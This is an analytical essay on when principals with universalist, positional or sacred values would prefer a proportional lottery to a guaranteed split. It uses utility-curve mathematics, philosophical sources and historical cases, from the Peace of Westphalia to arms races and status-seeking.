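# Values that gain little from partial implementation: universalist, positional and sacred

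## Shares, lotteries and the shape of utility

When people with different aims rely on the same agent, someone has to decide whose aims it will serve. Couples with a shared holiday budget face this problem, as do parliaments. It would also arise if a few very capable AI systems came to manage much of the world's resources, because the people and governments behind those systems would disagree about how to use them. A principal is any person or group on whose behalf an agent acts. Principals who disagree can fight, draw lots or bargain, and the usual advice is to bargain, since nearly everyone would rather be sure of a part than gamble for the whole. This advice may not fit some values, because their holders may see half a victory as worth far less than half of a full one and so prefer the gamble.

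In a sure split, each principal receives a fixed fraction of the resources or territory and runs it by its own values. In a proportional lottery, a single draw gives the whole to one principal, and each principal's chance of winning equals the share it would have received in a split.

*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, by the philosopher Harry Lloyd, describes J, an investment banker who donates most of her earnings. She has 60% confidence in a moral theory that favours global health charities and 40% confidence in one that favours future generations. She could divide the money 60/40, or she could draw lots at the same odds and give everything to the winner, which philosophers call a random dictator. The same arithmetic applies when the parties are two governments instead of two theories held by one person.

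A race for power can act as a lottery without anyone holding a draw. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a hypothetical case in which the United States and China, if they make no deal, each have an even chance of gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of nearly everything.

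### Comparing the two

The comparison requires a measure of how much each principal values each share, and economists and philosophers use utility for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an option's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A principal who follows expected utility theory picks the option with the highest expected utility.

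The zero point and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature. So for every principal one can set the utility of getting nothing at 0 and the utility of getting everything at 1. In symbols, u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The numbers in between then have a concrete meaning. If u(0.5) = 0.3, the principal is indifferent between a sure half and a 30% chance of the whole. (They do not allow comparisons between principals: 0.3 for one is not the same amount of satisfaction as 0.3 for another.)

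Suppose a principal has a claim to the share p. The lottery gives it utility 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is p. The split gives it the share p for certain, which has utility u(p). The principal does better with the split when u(p) > p and with the lottery when u(p) < p. Here, a value gains little from partial implementation when u(p) < p at the share p on offer.

### Concave and convex utility

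Utility is concave when each additional share of the whole adds less than the one before. Money is the standard example. In *Why Risk Aversion Isn't*, the economist David Friedman argues that people buy the more important things first, so a dollar gained at the top of their income matters less than a dollar lost lower down. Something similar may hold for ideals. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side can use limited control to secure what it cares about most, so further control matters less and less to it.

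Concave utility always favours the split because of Jensen's inequality, a theorem from 1906. It states that if a curve is concave, the utility of an average is at least as great as the average of the utilities. The lottery gives a principal the whole with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its average share is p. The split gives the principal that share for certain, which is worth u(p), while the lottery is worth p. So u(p) is at least p, and it is strictly greater for p between 0 and 1 if the curve bends. On a graph, the lottery's value lies on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a concave curve with the same two ends lies above that line.

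Two powers can both do much better by making a deal than by racing for control. In Forethought's example, the winner of the race controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. Both powers value each tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. An even chance of winning is therefore worth the same to each power as a guaranteed 100 units, while a deal could give each of them 5,000.

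Convex utility has the opposite shape. Each further slice adds more than the last, so the curve lies below the straight line, Jensen's inequality is reversed, and the lottery has higher expected utility than the split at every p. Tomasik gives the example of an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A brain made from half of all available matter would be worth a quarter as much as the largest possible brain, while an even chance of getting all the matter would be worth half as much. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, though worth being cautious about.

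Linear utility lies between the two shapes. Someone who values 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000 (an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, 2025) is indifferent between the split and the lottery.

The table gives the utility of a sure share for five principals, one for each curve. The bottom row gives what the lottery is worth at the same odds.

| Utility of a share s | Share of 40% | Share of 50% | Share of 60% |
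|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of s (concave) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| s (straight line) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| s squared (convex) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 1 if s = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if s is above one half, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Proportional lottery* | *0.40* | *0.50* | *0.60* |

In an equal two-way division, the first principal gets 0.71 from the split and 0.5 from the lottery. The second gets 0.5 from either. The principal whose utility is s squared gets 0.25 from the split and 0.5 from the lottery, and the one who values only the whole gets 0 from the split and 0.5 from the lottery. For that last principal, a guaranteed 99% is worth no more than nothing, so any chance of getting the whole is better.

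The shape of a principal's utility curve also determines what sure share it would accept in place of a chance of everything. Lloyd works this out for a theory whose utility is the square root of its share. For that theory, a sure 36% of the money is worth as much as a 60% chance of all of it, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. At even odds, the equivalent sure share is 25%. Two such principals would accept half of the whole between them, which leaves the other half to bargain over. Two principals whose utility is the square of their share would each need about 71%, which adds up to more than the whole, so no division can satisfy both.

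### Thresholds

The principal in the fifth row needs more than half, like a party that wants a working majority and has no use for extra seats. If it has a claim to 60%, the split gives it everything it wants, and the lottery would only add a 40% risk of losing. If it has a claim to 40%, the split gives it nothing it values, and the lottery gives it a 40% chance of complete success. Its values are the same in both cases, but it prefers the split in the first and the lottery in the second.

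Sorting values into those that suit compromise and those that don't can be misleading, because some utility curves are neither concave nor convex over their whole length. Threshold curves are like this, and so are smooth curves that rise slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Jensen's inequality can settle whether a share p is better than a p chance of everything for every p at once, but only for curves that bend one way throughout. For any other curve, one has to check whether it lies above or below the straight line between the utility of nothing and the utility of everything at the share on offer. A value that gains little from 40% may gain a great deal from 60%, so a small group with a modest claim may be right to want a lottery that a larger group with the same ideals would refuse.

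### The worth of a part and the taste for risk

A principal might prefer a lottery for the whole to a guaranteed share because its values gain little from a part, or because it likes to gamble. These two reasons are easy to confuse because expected utility theory represents both with the curvature of a single utility function.

Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* illustrates this for risk-averse choices with two people who would each rather have $50 than a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but does not want to risk ending up with nothing. An expected utility theorist who knows only this preference has to give both of them a utility function in which the first $50 adds more than the second, although Bob values the two equally.

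On the view that Buchak calls constructivist, the theorist has made no mistake about Bob, because utility is simply whatever quantity makes sense of a person's choices. Friedman goes further in the case of income and takes risk aversion to be nothing but the declining value of extra money. On a realist view, utility measures how much someone values a thing independently of any gambles, so the theorist has got Bob's utilities wrong.

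We can keep the two facts apart without giving up expected utility. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, imagine an ideal second good that people could trade against money when nothing is uncertain, and whose amount never affects how they feel about gambles over money. Those trades would show what each extra unit of money is worth to them. Alaoui and Penta prove that the ordinary utility curve then splits into two functions applied in turn. The first gives the worth of each amount of money, and the second, which has a single adjustable number, gives the attitude to pure risk.

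The same breakdown works for shares. Suppose a principal thinks half the territory does half the good but is moderately fond of risk, with the risk parameter at −2. Its utility for a sure half is about 0.27. A principal whose utility is s squared has a similar utility for a sure half, 0.25, but it may have no taste for gambling and simply think that half the territory does a quarter of the good. Both would choose an even chance of the whole territory over a sure half, so comparing u(p) with p predicts the choice correctly but doesn't show whether it comes from the principal's attitude to risk or from how much good it thinks a partial share does.

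The cause matters, though, when judging whether a compromise wastes something of value. Lloyd points out that the curves that represent choices under risk need not measure how much better one option is than another. He also sees no reason why a moral theory's proper share should depend on how much risk it tolerates. In his example, a bargaining rule that uses such curves cuts the health theory's share of J's money from 60% to 50% merely because that theory is risk-averse.

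Another worry is that many people do not follow expected utility theory. Buchak retells an example from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most people also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three sums fits both preferences. People seem to value certainty in itself, and a sure split provides it.

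Buchak thinks such preferences can be rational. In Buchak's theory, each person has a function r, separate from utility, for how much weight a chance of something better deserves. The lottery is then worth r(p) instead of p, and the split wins when u(p) is greater than r(p). If r(p) is p squared, an even chance of the whole counts for only 0.25, so a principal with a straight-line utility, who would otherwise be indifferent, prefers the split. A principal with utility s squared, who would otherwise prefer the lottery, is indifferent at every share. Stefansson and Bradley (2019) object in *What is risk aversion?* that such a function makes attitudes to risk wholly distinct from people's desires. Even so, someone who is cautious enough need not prefer the lottery, even if their utility is strongly convex.

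### Three kinds of value

People who argue for compromise usually assume the shape of the utility curve. Lloyd stipulates that neither of J's theories is risk-loving, and Forethought assumes that both great powers are risk-averse about their share of the future. Three kinds of value make these assumptions doubtful.

A universalist value is a rule or way of life that its holder thinks everyone should follow, such as not eating meat. It is also called totalizing when it leaves no room for other values, and its holder may feel that a wrong such as eating meat continues as long as anyone is free to commit it.

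A positional value concerns standing relative to others. For example, a runner may want to beat a particular rival and not care how fast either of them runs. An equal division may be of little use to such a person because it puts nobody ahead.

A sacred value, which psychologists also call a protected value, is a commitment that its holder refuses to trade for ordinary goods. A widow who would not sell her wedding ring at any price has one. Someone with such a commitment may see agreeing to give up any part of it as a betrayal of the whole.

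## Universalist religious and political visions: the case that a part is not enough

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, guaranteed three rival universal creeds a share of the Holy Roman Empire. Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists could broadly keep the churches and public worship that each had held in 1624. Pope Innocent X responded with a bull that declared the religious concessions null and void for all time. A larger Catholic share would not have met his objection, because he held that the Church had authority over every Christian and that no negotiator was entitled to give up that authority over some of them.

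Sayyid Qutb, an Egyptian writer whose books shaped modern Islamism, made a related argument in *Milestones* (1964). He saw Islam as a declaration to all humanity that people should serve only God, so God's law had to replace human rule everywhere. Some Muslims of the time justified jihad only as the defence of the Islamic homeland. Qutb thought they belittled Islam by caring more about the land than about the way of life. He did not want forced conversion, and thought individuals could choose what to believe once Islamic rule had removed the governments that stood in its way.

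Secular revolutionaries had their own reasons for thinking that a part was not enough. In *Principles of Communism* (1847), Friedrich Engels asks whether the revolution could take place in one country alone. He answers no, because the world market has tied peoples so closely together that none is independent of what happens to the others. Lenin later based the doctrine's reach on its truth, writing in 1913 that "the Marxist doctrine is omnipotent because it is true". David Althaus and co-authors quote this line in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay on how such movements might affect the far future.

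People who reject all of these creeds may still reason in the same way about slavery. The Missouri Compromise of 1820 admitted Maine as a free state and Missouri as a slave state, and banned slavery in the western territories north of a set line. To an abolitionist, this licensed slavery south of the line. A person enslaved in Missouri gained nothing from freedom in Maine. Opponents called abolitionists fanatics, as Katsafanas notes in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, but few people today would fault them for wanting to end slavery everywhere in the country.

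The abolitionist is plainly right that a part is not enough, in the sense that partial abolition leaves a grave wrong in place. But the argument doesn't establish the further claim that achieving half for certain is worth less than a 50% chance of achieving the whole.

### Nozick's three kinds of utopian

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick considers how different visionaries would view a divided world. He proposes a framework in which anyone may found any kind of community and people choose which one to live in. Monks, communists and capitalists can all try out their ideas. A community may be as strict as it likes with those who join it, but it may not force anyone to join.

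Existential utopians hope that their pattern of life will exist and be viable, so that those who want it can have it. They can support the framework wholeheartedly. They need only enough land and people to keep a community going. If 2% of the world is enough, a guaranteed 10% share gives them everything they want, while a lottery with a 10% chance of winning the whole world would give them a 90% chance of nothing.

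Missionary utopians want everyone to adopt their pattern, but only by persuasion. Nozick thinks they will support the framework too, though without much admiration for the variety it allows. They can use a small share as a base. Suppose a missionary movement has a claim to 20% and expects to eventually persuade 60% of humanity if the borders stay open. If it counts each convert equally, its guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.6 to it, where converting everyone would be worth 1. Winning a lottery would add little, because a movement that wants free assent has no use for the power to force people. It would care a great deal, though, whether the terms of the split allowed preaching and migration.

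Imperialistic utopians are willing to force everyone into one pattern, and they oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them. Nozick jokes that it is hard to please people who are unhappy "unless not everybody is satisfied". Under the framework they could still have a community run entirely by their own principles, but they would not control everyone else.

Nozick expects even most believers in a single best society to accept the framework eventually, because they think good people would choose that society freely. In a footnote he describes someone who would never accept it. This person thinks that a certain pattern is best for everyone, including the corrupt, that corrupt people would never choose it, and that there is no way to get from the present world to one without corrupt people. On these premises someone must impose the pattern forever, so this person cannot treat a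 small share as a step toward universal consent.

An imperialist can object to a divided world and still prefer it to a gamble, so one has to look at how they value each share.

### When "everyone" gives a straight line

Suppose a movement wants all people to live under its law, and each person who does so adds the same amount of value. Its utility is then linear in the share of humanity under its law, even though its aim is universal. The movement is therefore indifferent between getting half of humanity for certain and having an even chance of getting all of it and otherwise none. The same is true of an abolitionist who counts the people freed.

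A movement can strongly dislike what others do with their share and still value an equal split the same as an even chance of controlling everything or nothing. If each unit outside its control counts as a loss of b, a share s has a total value of s − b(1 − s). When b is 9, a region under the wrong law is nine times as bad as a region under the right law is good. An equal split is then worth 0.5 − 4.5, or −4. The lottery offers an even chance of 1 or −9, which also averages −4.

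This works for any b. The expression equals (1 + b)s − b, and adding b and dividing by 1 + b rescales it to run from 0 to 1, which gives u(s) = s. The dislike does not affect the comparison because the split makes a share of the bad outcome certain, while the lottery gives the whole bad outcome a probability equal to that share.

The formula does explain why someone might call a large share worthless. With b at 9, the total is below zero for every share under 90%, so a holder with 80% would prefer an empty world to the existing one and could sincerely call the situation a catastrophe. But losing everything is worse still, and an 80% lottery carries a 20% risk of that. Strong dislike gives no reason to choose the lottery over the split. It matters when somebody can destroy what is in dispute, since a movement that prefers an empty world to a shared one might destroy it.

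### What makes the curve bend

Some visions promise a benefit that comes only when no holdouts remain. Disease control can work the same way. Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox once it had disappeared everywhere, but an outbreak in one country would have forced the others to continue. Suppose a fraction c of the total value comes only on completion. Then any share s short of the whole is worth u(s) = (1 − c)s. If c is 0.3, a certain half is worth 0.35, while an even chance of all or nothing is worth 0.5.

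The loss from accepting the split is c times p, so it grows with the size of the claim. A movement entitled to 10% loses 0.03 by taking the split, while one entitled to 90% loses 0.27. The movement closest to total victory therefore has the most to gain from gambling.

A bonus for completeness need not rule out a deal. With the bonus c at 0.3, the movement would accept about 71% for certain in place of an even chance of everything or nothing. A rival whose utility is the square root of its share would accept 25%, as calculated earlier for Lloyd's example. Together they need about 96%, so both would prefer some division to the lottery. Such a division exists for any bonus below a third. But if the rival's utility is proportional to its share, it needs half, and even a tiny bonus on the movement's side makes an agreed division impossible.

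The bonus for completeness also depends on whether winning the lottery would let a movement achieve its whole vision. A movement that requires sincere belief from everyone would probably not get it by winning power, since some people would dissent in private. If the winner can never complete its vision, the bonus never applies, and value again rises linearly with the share implemented. A movement like Qutb's, which requires that no rival government remain, has a goal that a winner could more plausibly reach.

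Convexity can also come from relations between people. A vision of fellowship might place value in pairs of believers who deal with each other as believers. A world of 100 people has 4,950 possible pairs. If 50 of them believe, there are 1,225 pairs of believers, about a quarter of the total. The value is roughly proportional to s squared, where s is the share of people who believe, so a 50% chance of converting the whole world has a higher expected value than converting half of it for certain.

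This assumes that everyone mixes with everyone, but under a territorial split, believers live mostly among believers. If each person has a fraction m of their dealings with people drawn at random from the whole world and the rest at home, the utility is (1 − m)s + ms². When m is one fifth, a sure half has a utility of 0.45, close to the lottery's 0.5.

The same reasoning applies to the pain of living with dissent. Nozick distinguishes a small face-to-face community, where people can't avoid what offends them, from a nation, where they may know that nonconformists exist but don't have to meet them. Suppose every believer suffers from the presence of every unbeliever. Total suffering is proportional to the number of believers times the number of unbelievers, so the value of a share s becomes s − b·s(1 − s), where b is the weight given to that suffering. With b at 1, this is s squared. With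 b at 2, a guaranteed half share is worth nothing, and a smaller share is worse than having no believers.

So the shape of a person's utility depends on why they dislike idolatry. If they think it is bad wherever it happens, whether or not any believer knows about it, their utility is linear. If they mind it because believers must put up with it, their utility is convex, and good borders would remove much of the problem.

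A third source of convexity is insecurity, because a small revolutionary state might not survive among hostile neighbours. If a state with a share s of the total territory survives with probability q(s), its expected value is s times q(s). If q(s) equals s, the expected value is again s squared.

Here the curve bends because a small share may not be secure, not because of the values themselves. Althaus and colleagues give the example of Finland, which went to war with the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it could not trust Stalin to stop at the territory he demanded. Finland had no wish to rule the world, yet a partial settlement was still worth little to it. But they also point out that North Korea, with an economy of about $30 billion, deters much stronger powers because it could do them enormous damage. If small states can defend themselves that well, q(s) is close to 1 even for a small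 share and the curve is nearly straight. An outside guarantee of the border would have the same effect.

The table compares these cases with the lottery at three claims. In the last case before the lottery, anyone with at least half the world is certain to survive, and anyone with less has a chance of survival equal to twice their share.

| What the holder values | Share of 10% | Share of 50% | Share of 90% |
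|---|---|---|---|
| Each person or region, counted separately | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The same, with dislike of the remainder (rescaled) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| A bonus of 0.3 for completeness | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of believers, everyone mixing | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Pairs of believers, one dealing in five at random | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Each region, if the territory survives | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
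| *Proportional lottery* | *0.10* | *0.50* | *0.90* |

### Fanaticism and moral trade

Althaus and colleagues are concerned with a narrower group than universalists. They define ideological fanaticism by three traits that reinforce one another, which they call the fanatical triad:

- absolute certainty about facts and morals
- a view of humanity as split between a sacred in-group and enemies who are evil beyond redemption
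- a readiness to do whatever the cause requires, however violent

Each trait comes in degrees, and they think the most dangerous form needs high levels of all three. A hypothetical Nazi who updated on evidence could change his mind. Someone without hatred would have no motive for mass harm, and someone who hated but was not ready to use violence would not act on that hatred. They distinguish fanaticism from strong conviction, citing Martin Luther King Jr. as someone who held radical views but stayed open to evidence and rejected violence.

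The philosopher Katsafanas draws a similar list from writers since the sixteenth century: unwavering commitment, rigid certainty, and willingness to impose costs on oneself and others. Unlike Althaus and colleagues, he doesn't count hatred of an out-group as a defining feature. His early example is Thomas Müntzer, a German preacher who held that his own inspiration from the Holy Spirit overrode scripture and the authorities. Müntzer helped to lead the Peasants' War of 1524–1525, in which about 100,000 peasants died. The authorities tortured and executed him.

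Neither definition includes universality. A Nazi who wants supremacy for one people is a fanatic but has no way of life to offer everyone, and a missionary who would never coerce anybody is a universalist but not a fanatic. Evidence about how fanatics bargain therefore applies to only some universalists, mainly those Nozick would call imperialistic.

The essay argues that fanatics would block moral trade, partly because of what they want. Moral trades are deals between people with different moral views that leave the world better by the standards of each. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought call two sets of values resource-compatible when the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build one society that is blissful and wise. No such society could satisfy both Nazis and Jews, since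 the Nazis wanted the Jews eliminated. Althaus and colleagues add that fanatics often have insatiable wants. Most people, they suggest, would be content with a galaxy or two for their own purposes, but a fanatic may want to rearrange every atom in the universe.

Both points remove the usual gains from compromise, but they don't make the lottery better than a split. If two movements want opposite things and each values every region equally, their utilities are s and 1 − s, where s is the first movement's share. Every division then has a lottery that is exactly as good for both. Insatiable wants have a similar effect, since someone who values the thousandth galaxy as much as the first has linear utility. If either side's utility were even slightly concave, a split would be better for that side and no worse for the other.

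Two further reasons affect the choice more directly. Fanatics may see any compromise as a betrayal of something sacred and so refuse trade-offs, regardless of how much they want. Their promises are also hard to believe. Althaus and colleagues think a fanatic's threats are more credible than a fanatic's promises, because listeners know that the fanatic sees them as evil. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years before Hitler broke their pact and invaded the Soviet Union. That history is evidence against the claim that fanatics never make deals, but it supports the worry about insecurity, so anyone bordering such a movement should assign a low value to q(s).

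### The same charge against liberalism

In a comment beneath the essay, a doctoral student in sociology from Indonesia objected that confident, systematic worldviews whose followers consider them rational, universal and benevolent, such as liberalism, can be just as dangerous as zealotry. The United States presented liberal democracy as a path to freedom for all while it supported the anti-communist purges of 1965–66 in Indonesia, which killed between 500,000 and a million people.

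One of the essay's authors agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, and blamed fanatical anti-communism, which had divided the world into good and evil and justified any means. On this view, the killings violated liberal principles and can be condemned by them. Other commenters objected that a communist can also condemn Stalin in communist terms. The author answered that American officials had to hide such operations from Congress and the public because they broke the system's own rules, and that a free press and independent courts later helped expose them. Leninists, the author argued, concentrated power in one party by design.

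This is a reasonable answer about violence, but it doesn't answer the universal claim. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) sets a standard "for all peoples and all nations", and a liberal who accepts it thinks that torture in a distant dictatorship is wrong and that the dictator's sovereignty doesn't excuse it. Nozick's framework lets communities live in many different ways but forbids anyone to force others to join, so imperialistic utopians have to live under a rule they reject.

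Althaus and colleagues hold a universal value of this kind themselves. They warn that fanatics who controlled only 1% of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering, and they suggest extending human rights law to outlaw certain acts everywhere. They would also apply the principle to protect religious believers, by stopping people from gratuitously burning holy books.

Their concern fits the straight-line formula. Suppose that a region run by fanatics is 200 times as bad as an ordinary region is good. With 99% in good hands and 1% run by fanatics, the total is 0.99 − 2, or about −1, which is worse than an empty universe. A lottery with a 1% chance of the fanatics ruling everything has the same expected value, so anyone averse to risk would rather leave them the 1% than take the lottery. They also say that trying to disempower fanatics at any cost would itself risk conflict.

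### Socialism in one country

The best-known case of a universalist movement settling for a part is the Soviet Union. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917 expecting revolutions elsewhere in Europe, and their leaders, Stalin included, at first thought the new state could not survive without them. After the European revolutions of 1917–1923 failed, Stalin argued that the Soviet Union could build socialism by itself, and over the following years the party made "socialism in one country" its policy. Leon Trotsky still held that a workers' state in a backward country could not complete its task unless the revolution spread.

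Both sides wanted world communism. Much of their quarrel was over what a part could achieve and how long it would last. Stalin thought one country could build socialism, but he agreed that its final victory, by which he meant safety from foreign intervention, required revolutions in several other countries. In the terms used above, he thought s was worth having and that q(s) was below 1.

The episode shows that people who hold a universal doctrine can find value in a part. Someone who valued only the whole would have risked the Soviet state for any chance of world revolution. The episode is much weaker evidence about whether the Bolsheviks would have preferred a split to a fair lottery, because nobody offered them such a lottery. The Soviet Union covered about a sixth of the world's land. If its leaders thought that a revolutionary war had one chance in fifty of winning everything, then even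 a principal with utility s squared would have kept what it had, since it would value a sixth at about 0.03 and the war at only 0.02.

A sure split requires each side to give up its claim to the rest, and the Soviet leadership never did so. Stalin's supporters insisted that the policy was consistent with world revolution. Moscow ran an international organisation of communist parties until 1943, and after the Second World War it installed communist governments across eastern Europe.

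Refusing to settle is just as hard to interpret. In 2014 the Islamic State set out to build a caliphate across Iraq and Syria, as a step towards a global one. Althaus and colleagues estimate that it had tens of thousands of fighters and a budget of perhaps $2 billion, against a coalition backed by the United States, which spends hundreds of billions on its armed forces. They attribute the decision to fight partly to overconfidence, since religious fanatics often believe that God is on their side. A movement that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning will turn down a guaranteed half of its goal even if it values that half exactly half as much as the whole, so we can infer little from its choice to fight about how much it values partial success.

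## Status and relative standing: the case that only rank counts

In 1889 the British Parliament adopted a policy that the Royal Navy should be at least as strong as the next two largest navies combined. Only one country at a time can meet a standard like that. When Germany started to build battleships in large numbers a decade later, Britain's lead shrank even though it kept adding ships. Soviet leaders could count each new steelworks as progress whatever happened abroad, but a government that wants to be first has to measure its gains against those of its rivals.

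Economic growth does not remove the conflict. More people get cars and doctors, but there is still only one richest household, and only a tenth of households are in the top tenth. Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003), in *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, therefore treat status as fixed in supply. They also doubt that other kinds of prestige are much more plentiful now than they were centuries ago.

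Someone who cares only about standing may get little from a deal that makes both sides richer. In Forethought's example, two powers can take 5,000 units each instead of racing for all 10,000, and both find this far better than an even chance of winning. If they cared only about being ahead, 5,000 each would be no better than 50 each, because they would be level either way. The race would put one of them ahead, but whether it is the better choice depends on how they measure standing.

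### Four ways to measure standing

Suppose two parties divide a fixed total, with one getting the share s and the other 1 − s. The simplest measure of the first party's standing is the difference, s − (1 − s), which runs from −1 if it gets nothing to 1 if it gets everything. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this measure is linear in s, as it was for the movement that dislikes what others do with their share. So a party that wants the widest possible margin is indifferent between the split and the lottery.

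A party may instead care about the ratio of its strength to its rival's, whatever the gap in units. If its utility is the logarithm of that ratio, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is its share, every doubling of the ratio is an equal gain. The slope, 1/(s(1 − s)), falls until s reaches one half and then rises, so the curve is concave below one half and convex above it. A party with almost no share gains a lot from a small increase, and a dominant party gains a lot from taking its rival's last small share.

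The logarithm has no finite value when either side has nothing, so suppose that the loser of a lottery always keeps 1%. On a scale where 1% is worth 0 and 99% is worth 1, a 10% share is worth 0.26. The weaker party would much rather have that share than a 10% chance of winning, which is worth 0.1, and would accept a guaranteed share of about 2.5% instead of the lottery. The stronger party prefers the lottery because a 90% chance of winning is worth 0.9, while a 90% share is worth only 0.74.

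If only rank counts, the outcome is worth 1 to the party ahead and 0 to the party behind, or one half to each if a tie counts as halfway. The value to each party jumps when its share passes one half, as it does for a party that wants a working majority, so the weaker side prefers the lottery and the stronger side prefers the split.

Some parties may think a tie is as bad as losing. Two such parties would both prefer a lottery to an equal split, but they would not have to gamble everything. They could divide 99% equally and draw lots for the last 1%, which would give each the same chance of coming out ahead as a lottery for the whole. If they were also even slightly risk-averse about resources, both would prefer the smaller lottery.

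The plain ratio favours the lottery most. It can be written as s/(1 − s + c), where s is a party's share of what is in dispute and c is what its rival holds outside the dispute, which keeps the ratio finite when one side wins everything. This curve is convex throughout. If c is 0.5, total victory gives a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, while an equal split gives 0.5/1 = 0.5, a quarter as much. Each party would need a guaranteed 75% to match an even chance of winning everything, so no division could satisfy both.

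The curve bends more sharply when c, the rival's outside holdings, is small relative to the disputed total. If c is five times the disputed total, an equal split is worth 0.45, close to the lottery's 0.5. If c is a tenth of the total, it is worth 0.08. Gambling is therefore most tempting when winning would leave the rival with almost nothing.

| Measure of standing | Share of 10% | Share of 50% | Share of 90% |
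|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the shares | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Logarithm of the ratio (loser keeps 1%) | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Rank (a tie counts as one half) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Ratio, with c = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| *Proportional lottery* | *0.10* | *0.50* | *0.90* |

If a value is strictly zero-sum, the two sides can never both prefer the lottery to a split. Under the difference, the logarithm and rank, the two parties' utilities add up to 1 in every split, as they do in the lottery. Whatever one side gains by moving from the split to the lottery, the other loses. Under the plain ratio, the utilities add up to only 0.5 in an equal split, so both sides gain by drawing lots. Both sides prefer the lottery to an equal split only if the split gives each of them less than half the utility of winning.

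Few people care only about standing. Suppose a principal values resources by the square root of its share and values standing by the ratio with c at 0.5. A sure half is then worth 0.71 for resources and 0.25 for standing. If standing has 30% of the weight, a sure half is worth 0.57 overall, which is better than an even chance of everything, worth 0.5. The even chance is better only if standing has more than about 45% of the weight.

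All four measures tend to rise with s, so people who use different ones will mostly make the same choices when nothing is uncertain. The measures lead to different choices when the options are gambles.

### Why people who care about status may want lotteries

In 1948 the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage asked why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. Buying insurance suggests concave utility, and buying lottery tickets suggests convex utility. They proposed a utility curve for wealth that is concave at the bottom, convex in the middle and concave again at the top. Someone low on this curve insures against losses and still pays for a small chance of a much better life. Pryor reported in *The Friedman-Savage Utility Function in Cross-cultural Perspective* that the ideas behind the curve accurately predict which precapitalist societies gamble. Other economists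 complained that Friedman and Savage had simply put the convex stretch where the facts required it.

*Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk* (Robson 1990), a working paper that became an *Econometrica* article in 1992, shows without any special assumption that a concern for rank can lead people to gamble. In its model, people gain less from each extra unit of wealth, but they also care what proportion of the population is poorer than they are. Imagine a household with a wealth of 100. Ten other households have between 80 and 100, and forty have between 100 and 120. If the household bets 20 on a coin flip, it passes forty households when it wins and falls behind ten when it loses. If it cares enough about rank, it will take the bet, even though losing 20 would matter more to it than winning 20, apart from the change in rank.

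The household's utility is u(w) + kF(w), where w is its wealth, F(w) is the proportion of people who are poorer, and k is the weight it puts on rank. The second derivative is u″(w) + kf′(w), where f is the density of people at each level of wealth. The first term is negative because extra wealth matters less and less. The second is positive where the density is rising, and utility is convex where it rises fast enough to outweigh the first term. If the distribution has a single peak, this can only happen below the peak. Robson points out that this convexity makes a nearly equal society unstable, because a small win would lift someone past almost everybody.

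Becker and colleagues give a different reason. They assume that status makes consumption more enjoyable, for instance because people of high standing have access to clubs and friends that others don't. Suppose two people share 100 units of consumption, and only one of them can have high status. Each person's utility is the square root of their consumption, and high status doubles it. They are equally well off if the high-status person gets 20 units and the other gets 80, which gives each a utility of about 8.9. If they instead draw lots, and the winner gets both high status and 80 units, the winner's utility is 17.9 and the loser's is 4.5. The average is 11.2, so both prefer the draw, even though each would be averse to risk if their status were fixed.

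The result depends on status and consumption reinforcing each other. Becker and colleagues find that if high status were pleasant in itself but did not make consumption more enjoyable, the best lottery would still assign status by chance but would give the winner and loser equal consumption.

In the model, over a wide range of starting points, people gamble until they reach the same unequal distribution, so a policy that evens out incomes beforehand does little to reduce inequality. Becker and colleagues think that start-ups and risky careers serve the same purpose as lottery tickets, which might explain why people take such risks more often than the rewards seem to justify.

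Gambling for status can harm others even when the gamblers want to do it. In Robson's model, a winner pushes others down the ranking without compensating them, and Robson proves that such gambling lowers total welfare if the initial distribution of wealth is efficient. This problem does not arise in Becker and colleagues' main model, where people buy status at a market price, but Becker and colleagues agree that it does when status follows automatically from income rank.

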